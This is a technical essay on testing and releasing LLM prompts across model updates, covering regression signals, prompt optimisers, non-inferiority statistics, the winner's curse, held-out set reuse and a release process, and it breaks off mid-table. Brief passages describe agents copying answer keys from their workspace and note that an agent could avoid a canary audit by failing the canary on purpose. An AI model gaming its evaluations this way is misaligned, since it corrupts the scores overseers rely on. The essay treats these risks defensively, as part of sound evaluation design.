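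### Can developers predict which cases will break?

A migration would be easier if developers could identify the risky cases in advance. They could have people check those replies, or send those requests to the old model while it is still available. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a warning sign in the numbers the models produce.

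The study covered five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and tested them on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. A regression here was a task that the old model got right and the new model got wrong. Every update raised average accuracy but also caused regressions. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

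One candidate signal was the new model's confidence, the probability it gives its own answer. Another was likelihood drift, which compares how probable the two models find the new model's answer *y* of *T* tokens:

$$\Delta(y) = \frac{1}{T}\big[\ln P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \ln P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

A large value means the old model would have been unlikely to write this answer, so the update changed the model's behaviour on this item.

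To measure a signal, Sheng and Lu asked how often it ranks a randomly chosen regression as riskier than a randomly chosen item that did not regress. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The table shows the range over the five updates when nobody knows whether the old model was right, as is usual in a live product:

| Test | New model's confidence | Likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 0.59–0.63 | – |
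| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.57–0.76 | 0.51–0.64 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 0.51–0.63 | 0.51–0.59 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.55–0.79 | 0.52–0.76 |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.57–0.61 | 0.51–0.72 |

Most of these values are too low to rely on. Confidence predicts regressions on MMLU-Pro much better, at 0.82 to 0.85, when the tester knows which questions the old model answered correctly. Without this knowledge its predictions are much worse, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both models get wrong. Likelihood drift added useful information most often on programming and the harder mathematics, but not for every update. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

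Low confidence in the old model predicted regressions fairly well on multiple choice, but hardly better than chance on HumanEval. Testing only the low-confidence cases after an update would therefore miss many regressions.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs some regressions but loses some of the new model's improvements. Of three examples they discuss, only one produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on HumanEval (three problems out of 164). They chose the signal for each example after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance should expect a smaller gain.

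These are small open-weight models, tested with reasoning switched off, and the study measured whether answers were correct, not whether they met requirements such as citing a paragraph. Computing the signals also requires access to the models' internal probabilities, which hosted services often restrict. A developer who uses such a service has even less information and should rerun the whole test suite after an update, including the cases that look safe.

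### Lines written for one model's habits

Some sentences in a prompt describe the task, such as the $100 limit, and will apply to any model the shop uses. Others correct a habit of the model and are useful only while that habit lasts.

In April 2026, the instructions for OpenAI's latest ChatGPT model included an order to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant (Mother Jones, 2026). OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning creatures to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt called for playful language. During training, playful replies had earned high ratings. Users then found that newer models mentioned goblins even without that personality, in one case describing ovens as "filthy little goblins".

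The habit came from training, so the prompt could suppress it but not remove it. If the next model doesn't have the habit, the line will be useless and could make the model reluctant to discuss a customer's raccoon costume. The next model may instead have a different habit that the line doesn't mention. Developers can check whether the line still helps by running the new model with and without it, as Pham and colleagues did with blocks of an agent's notes. Many stored prompts probably contain less obvious corrections whose purpose nobody remembers.

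### Do optimised prompts fit only one model?

A prompt optimiser could produce many such corrections, because it keeps text that raises one model's score. Adding an instruction that this model doesn't need wouldn't raise the score, so the optimiser would tend to leave it out, and may delete an existing one if the metric rewards brevity. Both effects would fit the prompt more closely to the model it was tuned on. But optimisers also add facts about the task, which should help any model.

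Agrawal and colleagues tested this by having GEPA optimise prompts on Qwen3 8B and running them unchanged on GPT-4.1 mini. These are the scores on GPT-4.1 mini:

| Benchmark | Initial prompts | GEPA prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B | GEPA prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 65.7 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
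| AIME 2025 | 49.3 | 52.7 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |

The prompts tuned on another model raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2 points gained by tuning on GPT-4.1 mini itself. They also beat the prompts that MIPROv2 and TextGrad had tuned directly on GPT-4.1 mini. This is good evidence that optimised prompts can be useful on other models.

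But the share of the gain that carried over varied widely around the average, from 89% on HotpotQA to about 41% on IFBench's output constraints and about 28% on the two mathematics benchmarks together. HotpotQA's optimised prompt describes how to search for the second document a question needs, which is knowledge about the task. Advice on mathematics or formatting may depend more on the mistakes a particular model tends to make. Agrawal and colleagues did not test this explanation, and some of the differences may be due to chance.

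The experiment favours optimised prompts more than a real migration would, for two reasons. First, the initial prompts were minimal, so almost any explanation of the task could help a second model. The refund assistant's prompt already explains its task, so knowledge carried over from the old model would add less. Second, the benchmarks measured only the target metric. A prompt may stay accurate on a new model even though the model no longer follows the citation rule or a default that nobody wrote down.

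Surface features of a prompt carry over less well to a new model, as Sclar and colleagues found for prompt formats. If part of an optimised prompt's advantage comes from its layout or from a phrase that happened to suit the old model, that part may be lost when the model changes.

### When to run the optimiser again

The easiest first step is to run both the optimised prompt and the initial prompt on the new model, using the product's parser and output limit. If the optimised prompt still scores higher and meets every requirement on the full list, there is little reason to replace it. In the GEPA experiment, tuning on the new model would have added an average of 3.2 points, and another prompt search can introduce new violations of the requirements.

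If only a few cases fail and a person can see why, it is better to rewrite the relevant lines by hand, as Tursio did. This leaves the rest of the prompt as the developers tested it, but they still have to rerun every case.

A new search makes more sense in other situations:

- The optimised prompt does no better on the new model than the initial one. Its corrections have then stopped earning their place.
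- Failures are numerous and have no common cause that a person can name.
- The new model works differently in a way that much of the old text was written around. A model that reasons in a separate hidden block, for example, may not need the visible reasoning that Han and Kim's optimised prompts encouraged.

When the model changes, the search for a new prompt should usually start from the version that people wrote, with any newly discovered requirements added. The old optimised prompt contains useful information about the task, but also corrections for the previous model. A developer can check the useful facts and copy those that are true into the initial prompt.

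None of this is safe if the tests cover only the target metric, especially when the model's defaults have just changed. A team whose tests are this limited should write the missing ones first and keep using the old prompt in the meantime.

A team also needs to save the old model's outputs before the retirement date, because without them it can't tell which failures are new. In October 2026, a user on OpenAI's community forum asked for archived outputs from a June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5.

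## How much testing shows that a prompt change did no harm?

Saving the old outputs lets developers see which failures are new, but they also need enough test cases to detect a loss. Anthropic met this problem in April 2026 with Claude Code, its coding agent. The company's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so engineers manually added a line to the stored prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests found no regressions, and the line went live with the model on 16 April.

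While investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed that the length limit caused a 3% drop with both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April, four days after release. It traced the other complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort and to a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.

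InfoQ (2026) concludes that the original evaluations were too narrow to detect the drop. They may also have had too few cases, but Anthropic has not published the number. A drop in one of several evaluations can be due to chance, though that is less likely here because the drop appeared with two models. Anthropic also writes that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the line alone might have missed some of the harm.

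Anthropic has promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of single lines. Lines written for one model will apply only to that model. Any change that might make the agent less capable will get a trial period and a gradual release, and more employees will use the same version as the public. Broader evaluations would help most if the first set left out the affected tasks. If it had too few cases, Anthropic would also need to add more.

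### What "no significant difference" leaves open

A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the change had no effect. With few test cases, almost no result would be surprising, so the test returns "not significant" for both harmless and harmful changes.

In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 correctly rejected 20 of 20 flawed problems with one prompt and 19 of 20 with another. The p-value was 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 12, so the second prompt could have been much worse.

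Larger tests have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Suppose a new prompt lowers compliance by 3 percentage points and changes the result in 10% of cases, counting both new violations and repairs. By a formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), a test needs about 865 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that loss. With 200 cases the chance is 27%, so a team would usually find "no significant regression" and might release the prompt.

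### Non-inferiority tests

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new prompt, which fails unless the data rule out a loss larger than an agreed size. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one. For a prompt, the test has four steps:

1. Before testing, choose the margin *m*, the largest loss that would be acceptable.
2. Run the old and new prompts on the same *N* cases, and count the new violations *V* and the repairs *F*.
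3. Calculate the net regression and the upper limit *U* of its confidence interval:

$$\hat D = \frac{V-F}{N}, \qquad U = \hat D + 1.645\,\sqrt{\frac{(V+F)/N-\hat D^2}{N}}$$

4. Accept the new prompt if *U* is below *m*.

With the factor 1.645, a prompt whose true loss is exactly *m* would wrongly pass about 5% of the time.

Here are four invented results for the refund assistant with a margin of 3 points. In each of them, 10% of cases flip:

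| Cases | New violations | Repairs | Net regression | Upper limit | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.0 | 5.2 | no | not shown |
| 700 | 38 | 32 | 0.9 | 2.8 | no | yes |
| 700 | 48 | 22 | 3.7 | 5.7 | yes | not shown |
| 7,000 | 390 | 310 | 1.1 | 1.8 | yes | yes |

With 100 cases, the two prompts score the same, but the true loss could still be as large as 5 points. With 7,000 cases, the new prompt is clearly worse, but its loss of about one point is also clearly within the 3-point margin. The shop made the business decision to accept a loss of that size when it chose the margin.

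The margin should therefore depend on how much harm a failure would do. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends deriving it from something concrete, such as a service agreement, rather than picking a round number. The shop might accept a 3-point rise in malformed JSON if its software can retry the request, but hardly any rise in promises of refunds above $100.

A team that sets the margin after seeing the results can always find one that the prompt passes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also calculates its margins after seeing the results, but it claims only that they rule out effects above a certain size, not that two versions are equivalent. Where it could rule out only large effects, it calls the result inconclusive.

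The same paper warns that losses too small for a test to rule out can add up when a process repeats. With 687 cases, a new prompt whose true score is 1 point lower would pass a test with a 3-point margin about half the time. Ten such changes in a row would lower the score by 10 points, even though every accepted version had passed a comparison with the one before. The shop can prevent this by also comparing each new version with a fixed reference, such as the prompt it first released.

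### How many cases a test needs

The number of cases depends on the margin and on how often the two prompts give different results. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses this formula:

$$N = p_d \left(\frac{z_{0.95}+z_{0.80}}{m}\right)^2 = p_d \left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{m}\right)^2$$

Here *p_d* is the share of cases that flip. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve. They give a 5% risk of accepting a prompt whose loss equals the margin, and an 80% chance of accepting one that does no harm on average. With 10% flips and a 3-point margin, *N* = 0.10 × (2.487/0.03)², or 687 cases:

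| Share of cases that flip | 5-point margin | 3-point margin | 1-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 124 | 344 | 3,092 |
| 10% | 248 | 687 | 6,183 |
| 20% | 495 | 1,374 | 12,366 |

A margin one third as wide needs nine times as many cases. If the new prompt really scores 1 point lower than the old one, the test has to distinguish a 1-point drop from a 3-point drop. When 10% of cases change result between the two prompts, the test needs about 1,550 cases for the new prompt to pass 80% of the time.

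Singh applies the formula to equivalence tests, which must also rule out an improvement larger than the margin. The formula gives too few cases for these tests. A change with no average effect would pass only about 60% of the time, and reaching 80% takes nearly 40% more cases. The formula is correct for a one-sided test of whether a prompt change did harm.

Average scores do not show the flip rate. Singh compared 1,707 pairs of test results from original models and compressed versions, which store their weights with less precision to save memory. In 145 pairs the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they answered different questions correctly. Half of all pairs had flip rates of 12% or more. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and found no margin stated in advance for any of them. A shop can estimate its own flip rate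 by running both prompts on about a hundred cases before deciding how many it needs.

Running both prompts on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question rather than by their averages, because hard questions then affect both models alike. In 40 comparisons between open-weight models, Kotawala found that this method typically cut the number of questions needed by more than half.

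Cases that resemble one another carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose the shop has 700 cases, made by writing ten variants each of 70 customer stories. If the effects of a prompt change on two variants of one story have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of cases is

$$\frac{700}{1+(10-1)\times 0.3} \approx 189$$

A language model can easily generate more test cases from a small set, but they may add little information because they may not be independent. Kotawala calculated that 432 questions would be enough to tell apart two neighbouring models on a leaderboard if all the questions were independent. The models' strengths differed by subject, and allowing for that raised the requirement to 13,621.

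### Chance in the replies

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between replies to the same request from the luck of which cases are in the test. If each prompt runs *K* times on every case,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat D) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{cases}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right)$$

where σ²_cases measures how much the true effect of the change differs between cases, and σ²_runs measures the chance variation in the replies. Repeats shrink only the second term.

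In comparisons between language models, the chance variation was usually the larger of the two. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. Comparing average scores from single runs can detect differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

However, repeats do not reduce the number of requests. Suppose that 10% of the refund assistant's cases flip and that chance causes every flip. With five runs per case, the shop could test a 3-point margin on 138 cases instead of 687, but it would send almost as many requests. If the change affects some cases more than others, spending the same number of requests on new cases gives a more precise answer than repeating old ones. Repeats are worthwhile when good cases are scarce, for example because a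 specialist has to label each one.

They also help developers who want to know which cases a change broke. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared successive versions of open-weight models on 2,000 questions, with ten replies per question. A single run missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and flagged 25% of those on which it had not. The study covered model updates rather than prompt edits, but the same problem applies to a list of new violations, so a developer should rerun each item several times before rewriting a prompt to fix it.

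Repeating a test cannot correct for a change in scoring. When Singh rescored the same replies from one model, changing only the code that extracted the final answer, measured accuracy on school mathematics rose from 23% to 57%.

### The best of twenty equal prompts

So far the new prompt has been a single version chosen before the test. When an optimiser picks the best of many versions, the winner's score is usually too high.

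Imagine 20 prompts that are equally good, each with a true success rate of 70%. Each runs on its own 100 cases. Their scores will scatter around 70% with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, and the best of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the middle. The expected score of the winner is therefore

$$0.70 + 1.87\,\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.786$$

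A team that reports nearly 79% has gained almost 9 points from luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It can happen even with a sound metric and a judge that scores every case correctly.

Optimisers usually test all versions on the same cases, which reduces the effect. An easy set of cases raises all 20 scores together, so only the luck that differs between prompts can decide the winner. If any two of the prompts get different results on 10% of the cases, that luck has a standard deviation of √(0.10/200), or 2.2 points, and the winner's expected score is about 74%. The old prompt's expected score on the same cases is 70%, so the team would still see a false gain of 4 points.

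Testing the winner on cases that were not used to choose it removes this bias. Its expected score on the new cases is 70%, because luck on the old cases does not affect them. With only 100 new cases the score can still be several points off, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. Because choosing a prompt by its score biases that score, separate data are necessary even though no model has trained on the test cases, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out.

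Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in real optimisers. They ran GEPA with a small Qwen model on sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' requests and school mathematics. They then compared the gain on GEPA's validation cases with the gain on 600 held-out cases:

| Starting prompt | Task | Validation cases | Gain on validation | Gain on held-out cases |
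|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Question types | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| | Bank requests | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| | Mathematics | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Already optimised | Question types | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| | Bank requests | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Already optimised | Question types | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| | Bank requests | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The middle rows are the closest to a product in use, where somebody has already improved the prompt. In those rows, nearly all of the 25-point gain was luck. GEPA's published results do not have this flaw, because Agrawal and colleagues measured them on separate test sets. MIPROv2 showed a smaller version of the problem. On bank requests, its scores on 16 validation cases implied a gain of 5 points, but its prompts were 1.6 points worse than the one it had started from.

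A small validation set did not always lead to a worse prompt. On question types, GEPA's real gain was about 19 points whether it used 16, 64 or 256 validation cases, partly because smaller sets left more of the budget for trying new versions. MIPROv2 gained more from a larger set, improving by 11.4 points with 256 cases and 5.8 with 16. A team with few cases may therefore still find a good prompt, but it cannot tell from the validation score how good the prompt is.

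As a quick check, Hu and Tang scored the first and last prompts of their own optimisation runs on 64 fresh cases. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large to confirm a small improvement, let alone to show non-inferiority with a 3-point margin.

### Using a held-out set again

A held-out set is unbiased only until its results influence a choice. Suppose the shop tests an optimised prompt on it, sees a failure, runs the optimiser again, and continues until some version passes. If each version is bad enough to have only a 5% chance of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is

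$$1-0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

The set has then become part of the search, although no optimiser ever saw it.

The bias can build up over a long run. Hu and Tang let Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds, using the same 16 cases to decide which rewrites to keep. The measured gains from the first rewrites accepted in the opening round were 9 points too high on average. Late in the runs, the current prompt's measured gain over the starting prompt was almost 14 points too high. With 256 cases, the late error was under 2 points.

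Accepting any version that scores higher also lets in changes that do nothing or do harm. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small Qwen models that began with a harmful instruction, which one of the proposed edits removed. The rule "keep it if the score went up" accepted that edit. But of all the edits it accepted on a reused set of 40 cases, 30% to 42% did not improve performance on fresh cases, and 10% to 33% made it worse.

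ZayxShawn's alternative treats the test of an edit as a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and looks only at cases that flip. Each repair multiplies the stake by 1.5 and each new violation halves it. The tester accepts the edit when the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight repairs. If an edit is no better than the current prompt, repairs are no more likely than new violations, so the stake doesn't grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. That limit holds however often the tester looks at the results. An ordinary test no longer guarantees a 5% limit on wrongly accepted edits if the tester checks after every batch and stops at the first good result.

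With this rule, the models accepted the useful edit and almost nothing else. But the guarantee covers one edit at a time, so a run with 100 useless edits could still accept about five. Hu and Tang add that the guarantee fails if an optimiser first picks the best of several edits or reuses the cases from round to round. They also found that applying an ordinary significance test to every edit gave 7 to 12 points less real improvement on question types than keeping whatever scored higher. None of the stricter rules in their main experiment produced reliably better final prompts. For most teams it makes more sense to let the optimiser search freely and use the fresh cases to test its final result.

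When fresh cases are scarce, a team can use them both to choose a prompt and to score it, provided it keeps the two uses separate. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) freeze a shortlist of prompts after the search and take a separate pool of cases. They repeatedly split the pool in two, use one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and average the results. In their experiments, this method could reverse the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default one. However, the main version spreads its weight widely, giving two prompts that score 80% and 60% weights of 55% and 45%. Its result therefore describes a mixture of prompts, whereas a team releases only one and wants to know how that prompt performs.

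A held-out set lasts longer if developers learn less from it. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork and colleagues showed how a program can answer many questions about a set without letting people overfit to it, by adding noise and revealing as little as possible. A simple approximation is to report only "pass" or "fail". Developers will often have good reason to read the failed cases, but they should then move those cases to the regression tests and write new ones for the held-out set. In *RADE* (2026), Abbas, Hassani and Awad recommend testing every update on both a permanent regression set and a fresh set that reflects changed conditions.

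### Many requirements at once

In a search for significant harm, each additional requirement tested adds another chance of a false alarm. If a new prompt changes nothing, four independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 19% of the time, and 20 tests do so 64% of the time. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, but this makes real harm harder to detect. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of cases needed.

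Non-inferiority tests don't need this correction when a prompt has to pass one for every requirement. A prompt that does unacceptable harm to the citation rule has at most a 5% chance of passing the citation test, whatever its results on the others. But requiring a pass on every test makes harmless prompts fail more often. If a harmless prompt has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, its chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. To restore 80% overall, the shop needs about a 95% chance on each test. At a 10% flip rate and a 3-point margin, that takes 1,203 cases instead of 687.

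A gate with no margin, such as Han and Kim's, rejects good prompts even more often. If a harmless prompt has to pass on three requirements, and chance is equally likely to raise or lower each score, it will pass only one time in eight.

Each requirement has to be tested on enough cases, and some requirements apply to few cases. If one customer in ten asks about something the policy doesn't cover, about 69 of 687 ordinary cases test the "not covered" rule. To test that rule with a 3-point margin, the shop would need almost 7,000 ordinary cases or 687 written specifically for it.

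### Rare and severe failures

A margin makes little sense for the $100 limit, because it would permit some extra violations. Abbas and colleagues argue that severe failures should be kept out of averages and that each kind should have a maximum probability. They would reject a system that exceeds any of these maximums, however well it does otherwise. They also warn that a small average loss may fall mostly on rare cases with serious consequences. Their conceptual paper has no experiments, but arithmetic supports this warning. If 1% of requests are dangerous and a new prompt mishandles all of them, the average score falls by only 1 point.

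For such failures, the shop needs an upper limit on how often they occur. A clean test is weaker evidence than it looks. If the assistant breaks the limit in 1% of cases, the probability of seeing no violation in 100 independent cases is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

To find the highest failure rate *u* that is still plausible after *n* clean cases, set the probability of a clean test to 5%:

$$(1-u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad u = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

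With 100 clean cases the limit is 3%, and with 300 it is 1%. If there is one violation, the shop would need 473 cases in total to support the same 1% limit. It cannot discard the failed case, fix the prompt and count the other 299 as clean, because those cases tested the old prompt.

The shop can save effort by testing the riskiest requests. Suppose one request in twenty concerns an order above $100. A random sample would need about 6,000 requests to include 300 of these. If the shop instead writes 300 cases about such orders and the assistant passes them all, the shop can put the failure rate for these orders below about 1%. Failures on these orders would then make up fewer than about 1 in 2,000 of all requests. This assumes that the written cases resemble customers' real requests about expensive orders. Running one case 300 times would show only that the assistant handles that case reliably.

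Lower failure rates soon become impractical to demonstrate. It takes 2,995 cases without a failure to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 expensive orders lead to an unauthorised promise, and almost 30,000 to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 do. Every later change to the prompt or model would require another test of the same size, which is a further reason to enforce the limit in code.

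## What release process would keep a changing prompt dependable?

Few open-source projects test their prompts. For *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 759 test functions from 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications, and recorded which part of the system each one tested. About 1% tested a prompt and about 5% tested the model. Tools, parsers and similar components accounted for 30% of the tests in frameworks and 39% in applications.

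Developers may prefer to test what is easy to test. A single test can check whether an order lookup returns the right order, but testing a prompt takes repeated runs and often a judge to score the outputs. The study also covers only tests in public repositories, so it would miss evaluations that a company keeps elsewhere. Still, in many of these projects, someone could probably rewrite a prompt without making any test fail.

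Developers test the code that reads the model's replies more, but still not much. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied ten widely used agents and found that their tests ran, on average, 44% of the lines of harness code that depend on a model's output. The tests caught 34% of the small artificial faults that the researchers planted in that code, with results ranging from 4% for RD-Agent to 71% for Kimi Code.

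The best figures on documentation are older. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 931 commits (saved changes, each with a short message) that altered a prompt before August 2024. Only 204 of the messages, or 22%, mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts". A language model picked out the messages, so the count is approximate. The researchers also tried to compare replies before and after a change in 101 projects, but could do so in only seven because the others lacked suitable tests or example inputs.

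Prompts in that study mostly grew, with 440 additions and 129 removals. New text sometimes contradicted old text. One edited prompt told the model to write code 150 lines at a time but still ended by asking for the next 400 lines.

### A release sequence

The shop could put every change to its refund assistant through eight steps:

1. List the requirements, including those that the prompt doesn't state.
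2. Attach a check to each one and decide how much loss is acceptable.
3. Record the prompt, model snapshot, settings and harness as one version.
4. Write or optimise the new prompt without access to the held-out set.
5. Run the gates, cheapest first.
6. Release the new version to a small share of customers.
7. Monitor it.
8. Roll back if it crosses a limit that the shop set beforehand.

Unstated requirements take the most work to find. Complaints, training material for human agents and the current model's unprompted good habits are all places to look. The first two steps might produce this list:

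| Requirement | In the prompt? | Check | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON only | yes | The product's own parser | 3-point margin |
| Cite the policy paragraph | yes | Code confirms that the paragraph exists; a judge confirms that it supports the decision | 3-point margin |
| "Not covered" | yes | Written cases on which the policy is silent | 3-point margin |
| $100 limit | yes | Code and a judge look for promises | No violation in 300 cases about expensive orders |
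| Customer's language | no | Language detection | 3-point margin |
| No data about other customers | no | Written requests for such data | No violation in 300 cases |

The version record in step 3 should also include the output limit, the tool descriptions, the policy text the assistant searches, and the judge and its prompt. If the harness stores the version's identifier with every reply, an engineer can reproduce the conditions behind a complaint months later. The commit message should give the source and purpose of each new line, since these may not be clear from the text alone.

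During optimisation, the held-out cases need to be stored where no agent in the search can open them. Telling agents not to look is a weak safeguard when they have file access, as Wahi's copied answers showed.

In step 5, a script can first check within seconds that the four rules are still in the prompt and that the harness can fill every blank. Each new version then runs on past failures, and only versions that pass go on to the held-out set. Finally, when one version is left, a person reads the changes and looks for new sentences that conflict with old rules.

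Before any customer sees the new version, the harness can send it copies of live requests and save the replies, with payments switched off. This compares the two versions on the same requests at no risk, though the shop pays for two replies to each one. The next stage is to route some randomly chosen users to the updated version and compare the results, which Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes as common practice among providers. The shop should assign customers rather than messages, so that nobody's assistant changes mid-conversation. It should also compare the two groups over the same days, because complaints vary over the year.

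A small release reveals common failures quickly but rare ones slowly. Suppose the shop has 2,000 conversations a day and sends 5% of them to the new version. After three days, the new version has handled 300 conversations. If none failed, and the monitor would have detected a failure, that is enough to conclude that the failure rate is below about 1%. But if one conversation in twenty concerns an order above $100, the new version handles only five of these a day and takes two months to reach 300, so the shop still needs its written test cases for expensive orders.

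The shop can track several useful signals without a judge: how many replies do not parse, how many reach the output limit, their average length, and the shares of questions answered "not covered" or passed to a human. A sudden change in one of these helps the shop choose which replies to read, though it doesn't prove harm. Badagi and colleagues treat one passing run as weak evidence and consistently high scores over several weeks as strong evidence. They recommend continuing evaluation after release, partly because a provider may update a model without telling anybody.

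A rollback has to restore the whole version, because the old prompt in a new harness is an untested combination. The provider may have retired the old model snapshot by then. If an agent saves notes, those it wrote under the bad version also remain after the rollback, unless the harness labelled each note with its version so that they can be found and removed. A rollback also can't recover refunds that the assistant has already paid.

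### Events that should trigger a full retest

Badagi and colleagues would rerun the evaluation after every change to the code, the model or the prompt. For the refund assistant, that means at least these events:

- An edit to the stored prompt, however short. The line that harmed Claude Code was a single length limit.
- A new snapshot, a switched alias, or a move to another company that hosts the same model.
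- A different temperature, reasoning level or output limit.
- A change to the tool descriptions, the parser, the search, or the way the harness summarises long conversations.
- A new refund policy, which also changes the correct answers to some test cases.
- A new group of customers, such as the shop's first orders from Spain.
- A serious failure in use, after the shop has added that case to its regression tests.

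If the assistant saves notes, or if its code calls a model by a name that the provider can reassign to a different model, the shop also needs to retest on a fixed schedule, because these changes will not appear in its own files.

The shop should test a replacement judge differently, by having the old and new judges grade the same saved replies. Otherwise, higher scores from a more lenient judge will look like an improvement in the assistant.

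### PROCTOR, a worked case

Wahi built a system called PROCTOR after the failures in contract and compliance work. It divides optimisation among four roles:

- The Critic reads the current prompt and the failed training cases and diagnoses the cause. It may not suggest wording.
- The Optimizer turns the diagnosis into a small edit to the prompt, called a patch.
- The Teacher is a judge. It reads the patch and grades whether it would apply beyond the training cases, keeps the prompt's structure, is concise, and asks for something the agent can actually do.
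- The Orchestrator runs the tests, applies patches and keeps the records. It is the only one with tools.

The other three receive all their material as text and cannot open files, so they cannot read an old answer key in the workspace. No role both proposes a change and applies it.

A patch has to pass the gates in order. First come mechanical checks written in ordinary code. They reject a patch if it adds more than one worked example, edits more than two instructions, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the prompt's structure or output format. Next, the Teacher grades the patch. If it approves, the Orchestrator applies the patch and reruns the training cases. Write *M* for the mechanical checks and *T* for the Teacher's verdict, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and *A* for the pass rate on the training cases. The new prompt *p′* replaces *p* only if

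$$M(p')\,T(p') = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad A(p') \ge A(p)$$

The Teacher cannot overrule a mechanical rejection. After a rejection the Optimizer gets the reason and may try again, up to three times.

The last condition compares averages, so fixed cases can offset new violations and hide them. PROCTOR examines newly failed cases only when the overall pass rate drops, so a team that copied the design would need to add a separate limit on severe new violations.

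Wahi splits each suite of cases into fixed training and held-out sets. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher never receive a held-out case, and the Orchestrator receives only the overall held-out score, not which cases failed. If the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, the system records a warning. On the largest suite, optimisation raised the training score by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be coincidence. But the held-out set had only 19 cases, so a gain of 10.5 points is two cases, and rerunning an unchanged suite could move the result by one case. The seven compliance suites had fewer than 20 cases each, and PROCTOR keeps no held-out set for suites that small.

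Canary cases cover part of what the other checks miss. A perfect score on a suite that contains one should be impossible, so it triggers an audit before anyone trusts the result. This works even for a leak that nobody anticipated, because the trigger does not depend on how the agent got the score. Wahi concedes that an agent could avoid the audit by failing the canary on purpose. A canary case also has to stay out of the training cases, or the Critic may diagnose it as an ordinary failure and the Optimizer may write a rule to satisfy it.

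### What the gates caught

In about fifty rounds over ten suites, PROCTOR's logs record 13 rejections and reversions. The costs are orders of magnitude from one run on 100 cases:

| Gate | Cost | Events |
|---|---|---|
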